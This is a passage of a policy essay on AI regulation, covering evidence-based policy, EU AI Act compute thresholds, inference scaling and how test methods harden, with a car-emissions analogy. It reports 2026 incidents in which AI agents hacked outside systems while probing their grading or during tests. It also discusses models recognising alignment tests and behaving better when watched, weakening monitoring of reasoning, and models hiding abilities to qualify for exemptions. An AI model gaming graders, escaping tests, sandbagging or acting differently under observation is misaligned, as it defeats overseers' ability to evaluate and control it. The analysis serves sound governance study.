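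Their proposal holds up fairly well against these objections because it doesn't depend on knowing how dangerous AI is. They accept that limited understanding can be a good reason to postpone a substantive obligation, such as a ban on certain uses. But they see it as a reason not to postpone procedural obligations, such as registering a model or reporting an accident, because these produce the missing evidence.

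"Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy" lists 15 evidence-seeking measures, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. By February 2025, the EU had fully enacted nine of them. Britain, Canada and the United States had each enacted only one, the creation of a government AI institute. Of the seven jurisdictions compared, only the EU required incident reporting by law.

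Casper and colleagues consider the drawback of registration practically negligible because they think the worst outcome is some unnecessary paperwork. That seems right for a national register that officials can amend. But if a treaty defined who must register, that definition could be hard to change, even if each form took only an hour to complete.

### The case for resilience and ordinary rules

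Narayanan and Kapoor also think waiting for conclusive evidence is hopeless, but for another reason. They doubt that research will ever settle the main disagreements about AI risk. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They therefore want governments to prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong.

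They call their approach resilience, which means preparing society to limit the damage when something goes wrong. For example, governments could pay experts to find security flaws in hospitals' computers, and laboratories could screen orders for synthetic biology more carefully. These measures also protect against human attackers. A follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, extended the approach from possible catastrophes to more diffuse harms.

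For most uses of AI, this means relying on existing regulators. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) notes that American agencies were applying ordinary rules on employment, credit and housing to predictive software years before ChatGPT. But the agencies designed their current tools for predictive systems, so they would need new ones for generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor add that new AI laws can fix categories too early. If a law labels all of insurance "high-risk", it may treat software that reads scanned forms the same way as software that rejects claims.

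They support reporting duties and whistleblower protections, as Casper and colleagues do. They disagree with many safety advocates about nonproliferation, which means restricting who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning open-weight models. Nuclear nonproliferation depends on controlling enriched uranium, and they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. They also fear that concentrating AI in a few companies would make everyone vulnerable to the same failures.

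Narayanan and Kapoor would cautiously encourage open-weight releases now, while preparing to change course if AI develops differently than they expect. Governments can stop encouraging such releases, but they can't take back the models already published. This measure fits Collingridge's advice less well than anything else Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, and they acknowledge that it could make a superintelligent AI harder to control.

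Resilience also requires competent government. In their 2026 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor complain that the US federal government had taken no concrete action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. They warn that governments that don't invest in resilience may have to resort to harsher and less effective controls later. On their account, then, waiting has a downside even if AI is a normal technology.

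### What the 2026 incidents changed

In February, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet escape human control so completely that people would have no clear way to regain it. The incidents of 2026 did not go that far, but part of what had been a theoretical concern has now been observed. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, hundreds of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Other OpenAI agents attacked a software repository and tried to upload malicious code. Anthropic also had loss-of-control incidents.

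Kapoor and Narayanan concluded that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. In their 2025 essay, they had argued that companies would give a system serious responsibilities only after it had proved reliable in less important work. That safeguard was of little use here because the agents did the damage during tests.

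They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do, and they propose standards for how the companies organise safety work. But they think the incidents also support their view that dangerous behaviour will appear early, while agents are still clumsy and do fairly little harm. If this is generally true, waiting for evidence is less risky than it sounds, because small accidents will warn policymakers of large ones.

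Late disclosure weakens that reassurance. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* dates the attack on the repository, RubyGems, to May and the breach of an Australian government health portal to June. Both came before the attack on Hugging Face in July, but the public learned of them only after it. A small accident is a useful warning only if someone reports it in time. LawAI argues that US state laws may be poorly suited to such events, and that even the EU's reporting duty has important limits and may not cover testing before release.

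People also disagreed about the lesson. Many safety researchers saw a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, while security specialists mostly saw carelessness. Klonick (2026) argued in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed It* that self-serving hype about the Hugging Face breach was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes. In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) blamed faulty test environments and wrote that years-old security standards could have prevented the failures. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that known methods would have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, but doubt they will be enough for more capable agents.

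So far the incidents have led to many more calls for rules than binding rules. The Finnish and Norwegian statement and calls for safeguards from the heads of AI companies followed in September, but neither created an international obligation. In mid-November, Thallam was still suggesting that Congress could set up an incident-reporting system. Everyone from Casper to Kapoor would probably support one, so expert disagreement can't explain why the United States still lacked it.

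The opposition began before the incidents and continued after them. Casper and colleagues report that Jacob Helberg, before joining the State Department, said there was no "massive evidence" of discrimination by AI. The evidence of danger was much stronger when the White House rejected global control in September. This suggests that the demand for evidence was never the main obstacle in Washington, although five months is too short to conclude that the incidents will not lead to legislation.

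Support for stopping AI was weak even among Trump's opponents. In August, journalists asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they backed Senator Bernie Sanders's call for AI executives to halt development. According to MINT Research's *AI Buildout and Political Power* (2026), none endorsed it, though about half did not reply. At the time, most details about the other incidents had yet to come out.

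### Is it too late to call a halt?

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the UN General Assembly on 26 September that "it is too late to call for a halt". He cited the rivalry between the superpowers and the huge financial incentives of companies that already have frontier models (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

Both reasons concern what governments and companies are willing to do. The statement is literally true of published weights, which no government can recall, but not of models that nobody has trained yet. Training the most capable models takes enormous sums of money and large data centres, so only a few companies would have to stop. The United States and China could agree to require them to stop, though that looks unlikely.

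Slowing AI development is another way to gain time, short of a complete halt. In July, a group including the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo proposed extending the path to superintelligence from a single year to perhaps a decade (Axios' *First look* (2026)). Dario Amodei of Anthropic has since called for pacing frontier development. Neither proposal shows that a slowdown is politically achievable, but it is harder to call the idea obsolete when the head of a leading AI company supports a version of it.

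Balakrishnan said in New York that he was "not a believer in putting a halt to AI development", though he called loss of control "a very real risk" (IANS, *Singapore urges UN convention on AI risks*, 2026). He would apparently oppose a halt even if one were feasible, so his remark is weak evidence that a halt isn't feasible.

Governments may find it harder to monitor a halt to training dangerous models if they wait until many more organisations can afford to train them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect cheaper training to make it increasingly impractical for governments to monitor data centres. Bengio and colleagues report that the cost of training the best models is rising. Both can be right, because a company may spend more each year to build the best model while the price of matching last year's model falls.

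Balakrishnan thought there was still time for rules. In the same speech he called for rigorous testing before deployment, clear limits on what autonomous systems can do, and ways to intervene when they misbehave.

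## How AI thresholds, definitions and risk categories become fixed

A law that requires AI testing must specify which systems to test. Legislators have mostly used a compute threshold, so that the law covers every model trained with more than a set number of calculations. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The EU's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP, which would take a computer doing a trillion operations a second more than 300,000 years.

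Legislators use the number of calculations needed to train a model as a proxy for its capability, which is hard to measure directly, because models trained with more computation have generally been more capable. The Act's preamble describes the threshold as an initial one that should change over time, but it has not changed in the three years since negotiators agreed on it.

### From a rough proxy to law

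The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, added that chapter when they amended the proposal. In December 2023, the negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP of training compute. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) puts that year's largest model, Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The threshold was therefore a fifth of the compute used in the largest training run, and probably covered only a few models.

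The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities" and so poses a systemic risk, meaning one serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

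President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. His administration used the same threshold in its January 2025 export rules, the AI Diffusion Framework. The Trump administration revoked the order that month and dropped the export rules in May. California still wrote the threshold into its frontier AI law in September 2025, after the federal government had abandoned both rules that used it.

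Legislators who copy a number from another law don't have to defend a new one, and companies can use the same records to comply with several laws. But a number looks better supported when it appears in several laws, even if nobody has checked it again.

The last stage, in which a threshold enters contracts and company procedures, is harder to document because most contracts are private, but the incentives are clear enough. A developer near the threshold has to record how much computation it uses and budget for evaluations. A firm that modifies someone else's model may take on duties of its own, as Kumar and Manning point out, so it has reason to ask the supplier how much computation went into the original. Each of these arrangements makes a new threshold slightly harder to adopt.

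### The power to revise it

Article 51(3) makes the Commission responsible for keeping the threshold up to date. The Commission can do this by delegated act, a measure that it adopts under powers granted in the law and that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. National parliaments do not have to ratify the change. The threshold is therefore very easy to revise by the standards of international rules.

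The Commission "shall" amend the thresholds "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art, but the article sets no date for a review. It gives two examples of developments that might justify a change, better algorithms and more efficient hardware, and these can be reasons to move a threshold in opposite directions. Better algorithms let a developer build an equally capable model with less computation, which is a reason to lower the threshold. More efficient hardware makes computation cheaper, so more developers cross the threshold, and a regulator who wants to concentrate on the most advanced models would raise it.

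The Commission has to decide what the threshold is for before it can update it. The threshold should probably fall if the purpose is to catch every model above a certain level of danger, but it should rise if the purpose is to supervise the leading developers. Kumar and Manning note that the EU can move it either way.

Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update to the AI Act's compute threshold and that the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold was still the original 10^25 FLOP on 27 July 2026, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. The Digital Omnibus package amended other parts of the Act that year but not the threshold. As of early December 2026, there is no sign that the Commission has changed it.

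An easy revision procedure has not been enough to produce a revision. Bertuzzi describes a tension between adapting the rules and keeping them predictable for companies. The politics probably also favor leaving the threshold alone. Raising it would release some developers from their duties just after AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, while lowering it would extend those duties to more developers while European governments are worried about competitiveness.

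### How many models it catches

By April 2025, developers had publicly released about 30 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. To forecast how many would follow, Kumar and Manning projected that the world's total AI computation would grow about fourfold a year. They assumed that training released models would use 40 percent of it in 2025 and 2026, and 30 percent in 2027 and 2028. They divided this training computation among large and small models in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, models within a factor of ten of the largest used about 90 percent of the total.

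| Fixed threshold | Public models in April 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2028 | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

The number of models crossing each threshold also grows each year. These totals only approximate the number of models the EU would have to supervise. They include some models that won't be offered in Europe and some that came out before the duties applied. But the forecast omits modified versions, and its database covers only notable models, so it may miss less prominent ones.

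A firm count for late 2026 is hard to find. Epoch AI, the research group whose data Kumar and Manning used, has identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10^25 FLOP. That figure is undated, but it is probably old because it is so close to the one for April 2025. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026 that tens of models were expected to cross the threshold in the coming months.

Raising the EU's threshold tenfold, to 10^26 FLOP, would reduce the Commission's caseload only briefly. xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be above that level. Epoch AI projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, as many as were above the EU's existing threshold in April 2025. On these figures, the caseload would return to its April 2025 level after about 21 months.

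Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold, which covers any model trained with at least a tenth of the computation used in the largest training run so far. In their median forecasts, it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year. In 2023 this threshold would have been 5 × 10^24 FLOP, below the EU's. It would have risen above the EU's when the largest run passed 10^26 FLOP.

A compute threshold that rises as developers train larger models keeps a regulator's workload manageable, but a model doesn't become safer because someone else has trained a bigger one. If a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can help a novice make a weapon, it can still do so after the threshold has risen above that level. Developers would also have trouble planning, since a rival's unannounced training run could change which rules apply to them. A moving threshold therefore suits a regulator with limited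 staff better than one trying to contain a particular danger.

### More capability without more training

Some capable models fall below the threshold and so are not counted. A developer can also improve a model's answers by using more computation each time someone uses the model, for instance by having it reason for longer or try many solutions and choose the best. This extra computation, known as inference scaling, does not count toward the EU's presumption.

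Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives the rule of thumb that multiplying the computation a model uses for each task by ten improves performance about as much as multiplying its training computation by 10^0.7, or roughly five. By this rule, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual computation for each task would perform like one trained with about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, which Ord rounds to 10^27. Ten thousand is four factors of ten, so the exponent rises by 0.7 × 4, from 24 to 26.8.

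| Hypothetical model | Training computation | Extra computation in use | Performs like a model trained with | Above the EU line? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | None | 2 × 10^25 FLOP | Yes |
| B | 10^24 FLOP | 27 times | 10^25 FLOP | No |
| C | 10^24 FLOP | 10,000 times | 6 × 10^26 FLOP | No |

On these assumptions, model A is less capable than model C, yet only A triggers the presumption. The threshold is too narrow because it excludes C, and also too broad if A is not dangerous. Moving it can fix only one of these errors. Raising it to 10^26 FLOP would exclude both models, while lowering it to 10^23 would include both, along with a great many weaker ones.

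The rule of thumb is rough because estimates in the studies behind it range from half an order of magnitude to a full one for the gain from each tenfold increase in computation, which would place model C between 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP. Extra computation also helps most with tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer, and with many methods the gains eventually level off. Few people could afford to run model C at full strength on every question, though someone planning a cyberattack might need it for only a few questions.

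Ord considers counting the computation used to run a model as well as to train it, but this would make the model's legal status depend on how somebody uses it. Another possibility is a second, lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models given the extra training needed to benefit from longer reasoning. Ord concedes that this would be more complicated and less clear-cut. It would also cover many more models as reasoning becomes standard.

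Besides inference scaling, developers can stay under a threshold by fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, or expanding an already trained model, according to research cited in *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026). Counting all the computation that went into a model could cover some of these methods, if the developer knows and discloses the model's history.

Training is also becoming more efficient. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, then compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 needed about 44 times less computation than in 2019 for the same result. At that average rate, matching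 a 10^25 FLOP model from 2023 would take about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026. But their largest experiments used 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, so the exact figures may not apply to models that large.

### What OpenAI's loss data add

In November 2026 OpenAI published figures that may show a much sharper change at the frontier. They cover pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model's pretraining loss is its average error on text it has not seen, so a lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measured this loss for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code.

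In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computation used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

For a compute threshold, the cause of OpenAI's progress matters more than its speed. If OpenAI has found much more efficient ways to train, 10^25 FLOP now produces a considerably stronger model than it did in 2025, and models below the threshold become more capable each month. If OpenAI simply used more compute, the threshold would still capture the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, attributes the progress to both, arguing that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied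 two years of accumulated research at once and used its spare computing power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that Ord suspects the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test sample was small.

The acceleration therefore justifies reviewing the threshold but is little help in choosing a new one. It also weakens one part of Ord's case, which dates from a time when larger pretraining runs seemed to be yielding only modest gains. Pretraining has since become a major source of progress again.

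OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants companies to use loss, along with other measurements, to set "common limits". Each company would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Unlike a FLOP count, loss reflects gains in efficiency. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that it misses reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on loss would encourage companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own.

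The EU's measure is better on this point because it counts all training computation, including reinforcement learning. Loss is also difficult to compare between companies, since it depends on the test data and on how a model divides text into pieces. Pachocki's proposal is voluntary and includes no universal figure. But if governments later want a number for a treaty, an obvious choice would be a limit that the leading companies already use, and the treaty would then have the same flaws.

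### Why regulators still count computation

The best argument for compute thresholds is that they let a regulator act early. A developer has to reserve chips and plan a large training run in advance, so it can usually tell before training ends whether the model will cross the threshold, whereas tests for dangerous capabilities require a model to test. The Act uses this by requiring a developer to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will reach the threshold.

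Computation is also fairly easy to measure. Engineers can estimate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. A company might misreport the total, but outsiders can check the figure for a large run against chip purchases and electricity use.

Defenders of thresholds generally want them as a first filter, followed by capability tests and monitoring. Ansari, who is critical of thresholds, accepts this role and calls them necessary but not sufficient. Catching too many models is a less serious error for a filter than missing dangerous ones, because a developer can show that a harmless model is harmless, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may never be examined. This is an argument against raising the EU's threshold just because it catches more models than it used to.

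A threshold that selects AI models for scrutiny is only useful if somebody examines them. The EU AI Office's safety unit has about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. If the median forecast of 165 models above the threshold by the end of 2028 is right, there would be about four models for each person, and the same staff would also have to look for dangerous models below the threshold.

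### When the duties begin

Legal categories can be harder to change than numerical thresholds, although thresholds attract most of the criticism. The AI Act follows the pattern of EU product law, where many duties begin when a company places a product on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. The exemption was reasonable for most research, since experiments rarely hurt anyone outside the laboratory, and legislators expected AI to reach the public as a finished product.

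In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face, during testing. According to Uuk's October newsletter, the New York Times judged that the breach fell into a "murky area" for enforcement because the EU AI Act generally exempts testing before release. By mid-October the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, and it was still unclear whether the Act covers models that escape during tests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

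The exemption may be narrower than it looks. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the Act can apply once a company starts using a system internally, even if the company never sells it. The exemption would then depend largely on whether the agents were being tested or were already doing work for the company. That distinction is becoming difficult to draw because AI developers increasingly use unreleased models to write code and run experiments. Developers probably also keep their existing duties for a released model while they test it further, which would narrow the exemption again.

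The Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines of up to 3 percent of global turnover began on 2 August, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. The break-in had become known only days earlier. Uuk reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed. The answers may provide useful evidence without settling whether the Act applied.

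The Commission can't close this gap by lowering the compute threshold, because even a threshold of zero would leave exempt testing outside the law. Its power under Article 51(3) covers only thresholds, benchmarks and indicators, so changing the testing exemption would need new legislation from Parliament and the Council.

### A definition with many copies

The legal definition of an AI system has spread further than any threshold. In 2019, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, defined an AI system as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. The US Congress used very similar wording in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and the 2023 executive order took its definition from that law.

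The OECD revised its definition in November 2023, after chatbots and image generators had become popular. It added "content" to the list of outputs and no longer required humans to define the objectives. The EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI closely follow the new version, while the 2020 US law kept the old one. When an organisation revises a definition, the laws that copied it don't change automatically, and each has its own amendment procedure.

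So far the damage seems small. A court could easily treat a chatbot's answer as a recommendation or prediction, and a common vocabulary helps companies that work in several countries. The definition has also held up better than the thresholds, largely because it is so broad. It covers only what counts as AI, while the less durable choices tend to be in the provisions that determine which AI is dangerous.

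### Thresholds in proposed treaties

Proposals for an AI treaty use compute thresholds for different purposes. The conditional AI safety treaty, which the Existential Risk Observatory has promoted, would use one to decide which models need strict oversight. Auditors would examine models above the threshold and their developers' security and management. A network of national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risk were unacceptable. The proposal is meant to adapt as research improves, so the threshold need not be final.

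Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, published a much stricter draft agreement in 2025. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and require monitoring of those between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also set a separate, lower limit on further training of existing models. A technical body set up by the agreement could adjust the limits.

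Under the conditional treaty, an outdated threshold would send auditors to the wrong models, but they could discover the mistake when they examined one. The stricter draft uses the threshold to separate legal training from illegal training. A dangerous run could therefore be legal if the threshold were too high, and states would ban useful work for no benefit if it were too low.

The stricter draft would also ban research that would make training much more efficient, so that its threshold goes out of date more slowly. If the ban held, training with 10^24 FLOP would continue to produce roughly the same capability, and the threshold would need fewer revisions. But inspectors can count chips more easily than they can detect a new algorithm on a researcher's laptop. Inference scaling would also remain a problem even with a perfect research ban, because model C in the example above was trained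 with exactly 10^24 FLOP. The draft would have states verify how chips are used as well as where they are, which could reveal when a permitted model is run with very large amounts of computation.

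## How test methods harden when compliance depends on them

Once a model crosses a compute threshold, somebody has to test it. If a rule names the test, replacing that test can be as hard as changing the threshold.

Test methods usually harden gradually. A regulator writes a test into a rule because it is the best one available. Manufacturers and testing laboratories then invest in it. Engineers learn which design changes improve the score, including some that do nothing for the safety or cleanliness the test was meant to measure. The score then becomes a less reliable measure of those qualities, an effect often called Goodhart's law after the British economist Charles Goodhart. By the time regulators want a better test, companies have designed a generation of products around the old one, and many of those products would do worse on its replacement. This can happen without fraud, because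 an engineer with a limited budget will spend it where the score improves most.

### The European driving cycle

Europe used to measure the fuel consumption and emissions of new cars with a laboratory test called the New European Driving Cycle. The car ran on rollers and followed a fixed pattern of speeds for just under 20 minutes. The two parts of the cycle date from 1970 and 1990 and appear in UN Regulations 83 and 101, according to Wikipedia's *Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure*. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, reports that China used the cycle too (ICCT, 2017).

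In 2009 the EU set mandatory targets for the average carbon dioxide emissions of manufacturers' new cars, with penalties for missing them. It used this test to judge compliance. Official emissions had been falling by about 1 percent a year, but after the targets were set they fell by about 3 percent a year. Carmakers met the 2015 target two years early.

New cars' carbon dioxide emissions fell much less on the road than in official laboratory tests. *From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) combined data on about 1.3 million cars from 15 sources in eight European countries. Cars new in 2001 emitted about 8 percent more on the road than in the laboratory, and cars new in 2017 emitted 39 percent more. Over that period, average official emissions fell by 51 grams per kilometre, from 170 to 119, but the estimated average on the road fell by only about 19, from 182 to 163.

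Carmakers caused most of the growth in the gap by optimising for the test and using its loopholes. For example, they supplied the air and rolling resistance figures that laboratories used to set the rollers, and independent testers measured higher resistance. RTÉ's *Carmakers wants delay to new EU rules on emission tests* reported in 2015 that carmakers could also test on unrealistically smooth surfaces and tape up doors and windows. Air conditioning stayed off during the test, although almost every new car had it.

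Tietge and colleagues found that the gap between official and real-world fuel consumption tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, as one would expect if engineers were designing for the test. Changes in how people drove could not explain the trend. But the gap was already growing before 2009, so the EU targets can't be the only cause. Many governments also based car taxes on the official figures, which gave manufacturers another reason to lower them. Eleven of those governments lost about €10 billion in tax revenue in 2016 because of the gap, and a typical buyer spent about €400 a year more on fuel than the official figures implied.

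Work on a replacement began before the EU targets took effect:

| Year | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 2007 | A UN forum on vehicle rules sets up a group to plan a new test |
| 2009 | The group's road map appears, and the EU adopts targets based on the old test |
| 2013 | UN experts agree on the text |
| 2014 | The UN forum adopts it |
| 2017 | The EU requires the new test for new types of car |
| 2018 | The EU requires it for all new cars |
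| 2021 | The EU first uses the new results for its carbon dioxide targets |

It therefore took ten years to make the new test compulsory for anyone, and 14 to use it for the targets. Some of that time went into necessary work. According to ICCT (2013), the designers drew on more than 765,000 kilometres of driving data from Europe, the United States, India, Korea and Japan. They wanted a single worldwide test so that manufacturers would not have to certify the same car several times, but the United States left the process early.

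Carmakers also resisted. In May 2015 their European association wrote in a leaked paper that it could not envisage testing under the new rules before January 2020, more than two years after the date the Commission wanted. That September, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect official tests and reduce their pollution only during them. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that the scandal sped up approval of the new test.

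Replacing the test also meant converting the targets, which created a new loophole. The EU had promised carmakers that the new targets would be about as strict as the old ones. Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* gives the conversion formula:

new target for 2021 = old target for 2020 × (average on new test in 2020 ÷ average on old test in 2020)

Suppose a manufacturer had an old target of 95 grams and averaged 95 on the old test and 114 on the new one. Its new target would be 114. If it declared 120 grams on the new test, its target would rise to 120. A later cut of 30 percent would then leave it with a limit of 84 grams instead of 80. Under the rules, officials checked that declared emissions were not too low, but nobody had thought to check whether they were too high. The EU later based its targets for 2025 and beyond on measured values, which removed most of this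 incentive.

The European Court of Auditors cites estimates that the new test closed about half of the gap. But *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026) found that the gap for petrol and diesel cars, including ordinary hybrids, grew from 18 percent in 2021 to 19 percent in 2023. Plug-in hybrids emitted about five times their official figure, mainly because the test greatly overstates how much owners drive on electricity.

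### AI tests age faster

FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, appeared in July 2025, when the best AI model solved about 5 percent of them. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 percent on a revised version, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI, which runs the benchmark, declared the tier saturated, meaning that scores are too close to the maximum to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones. The benchmark lasted 14 months, whereas Europe took 14 years to move its car targets to a new test.

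Humanity's Last Exam, which covers many academic subjects, has aged nearly as quickly. The best score was 8 percent in Phan and colleagues' *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 scored 74.2 percent with tools. The exam's makers have already issued a refined version with 1,000 questions.

These benchmarks became outdated mostly because models improved, whereas the car test became outdated largely because manufacturers learned to exploit it. A saturated test of a dangerous skill is still informative, since it shows that models have the skill. But if a treaty signed in early 2025 had tried to single out exceptional models by reserving its strictest duties for those scoring above 50 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, those duties would have applied to no model at first and would now apply to models that are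 no longer exceptional. Tying duties to the score would also give developers a reason to tune their models to the test, as carmakers did with their cars.

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to detect a test, but AI models can learn to detect one without anyone intending it. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined covert behaviour in AI models, such as secretly breaking rules. The models' written reasoning often showed that they had recognised an alignment test. The paper also found causal evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour and that unawareness increased it. A model may therefore behave better in a test than in use.

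A bad result can also be partly a product of the test. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. The models might have been more careful if nobody had told them they were in a simulation.

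Other ways of inspecting a model also become outdated. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that reading a model's written reasoning is becoming a weaker check. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, changed its research priorities the same month. A rule written around any of these methods would probably have needed revision within a year or two.

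### What the EU Code of Practice requires

Test methods are now becoming part of compliance through the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Developers that don't sign must still obey the Act and show their compliance in some other way.

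The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations but doesn't name a compulsory test. It lists possible methods, including question sets, attacks by human testers and studies of how much a model helps people do something dangerous. Developers must also include open-ended testing to look for behaviour they did not expect. They must draw out as much of the model's capability as a relevant attacker could, and reduce the risk that it deliberately underperforms. The Code could therefore remain useful even if any single benchmark became saturated.

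The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) has no fixed numerical measures of performance, and it states that none should be expected in the final version. Its numbers mostly concern procedure. For instance, it treats 20 working days as an appropriate minimum for most evaluations and requires developers to give the AI Office at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation.

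One provision does give benchmark scores a legal use. Developers can skip independent external evaluation for a particular risk if their model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that add no material risk. This reverses the usual incentive to score high, because a company that wants the exemption benefits from a low score. The company therefore has less reason to find out everything its model can do, and a model that hides its abilities would help the company qualify.

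The other conditions limit the danger. The developer must have no reasonable grounds to believe that the new model is materially riskier, and must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the reference model no longer qualifies as safe, the developer has six months to find another or complete the work it skipped. Even so, this provision is the most likely to make particular benchmarks commercially valuable, so the regulator should watch which ones companies choose.

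Each developer must reassess its own safety framework at least every 12 months after releasing a model, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The AI Office can organise changes to the Code itself without new legislation, but in September 2026 the Commission was still offering the July 2025 version. A taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, discusses how to apply the Code, and CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) reports that safety measures were on the agenda in July 2026. If the taskforce's members settle on a usual testing method, developers could find it hard to use a different one, even though no rule names that method.

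### Standards bodies and the safety institutes

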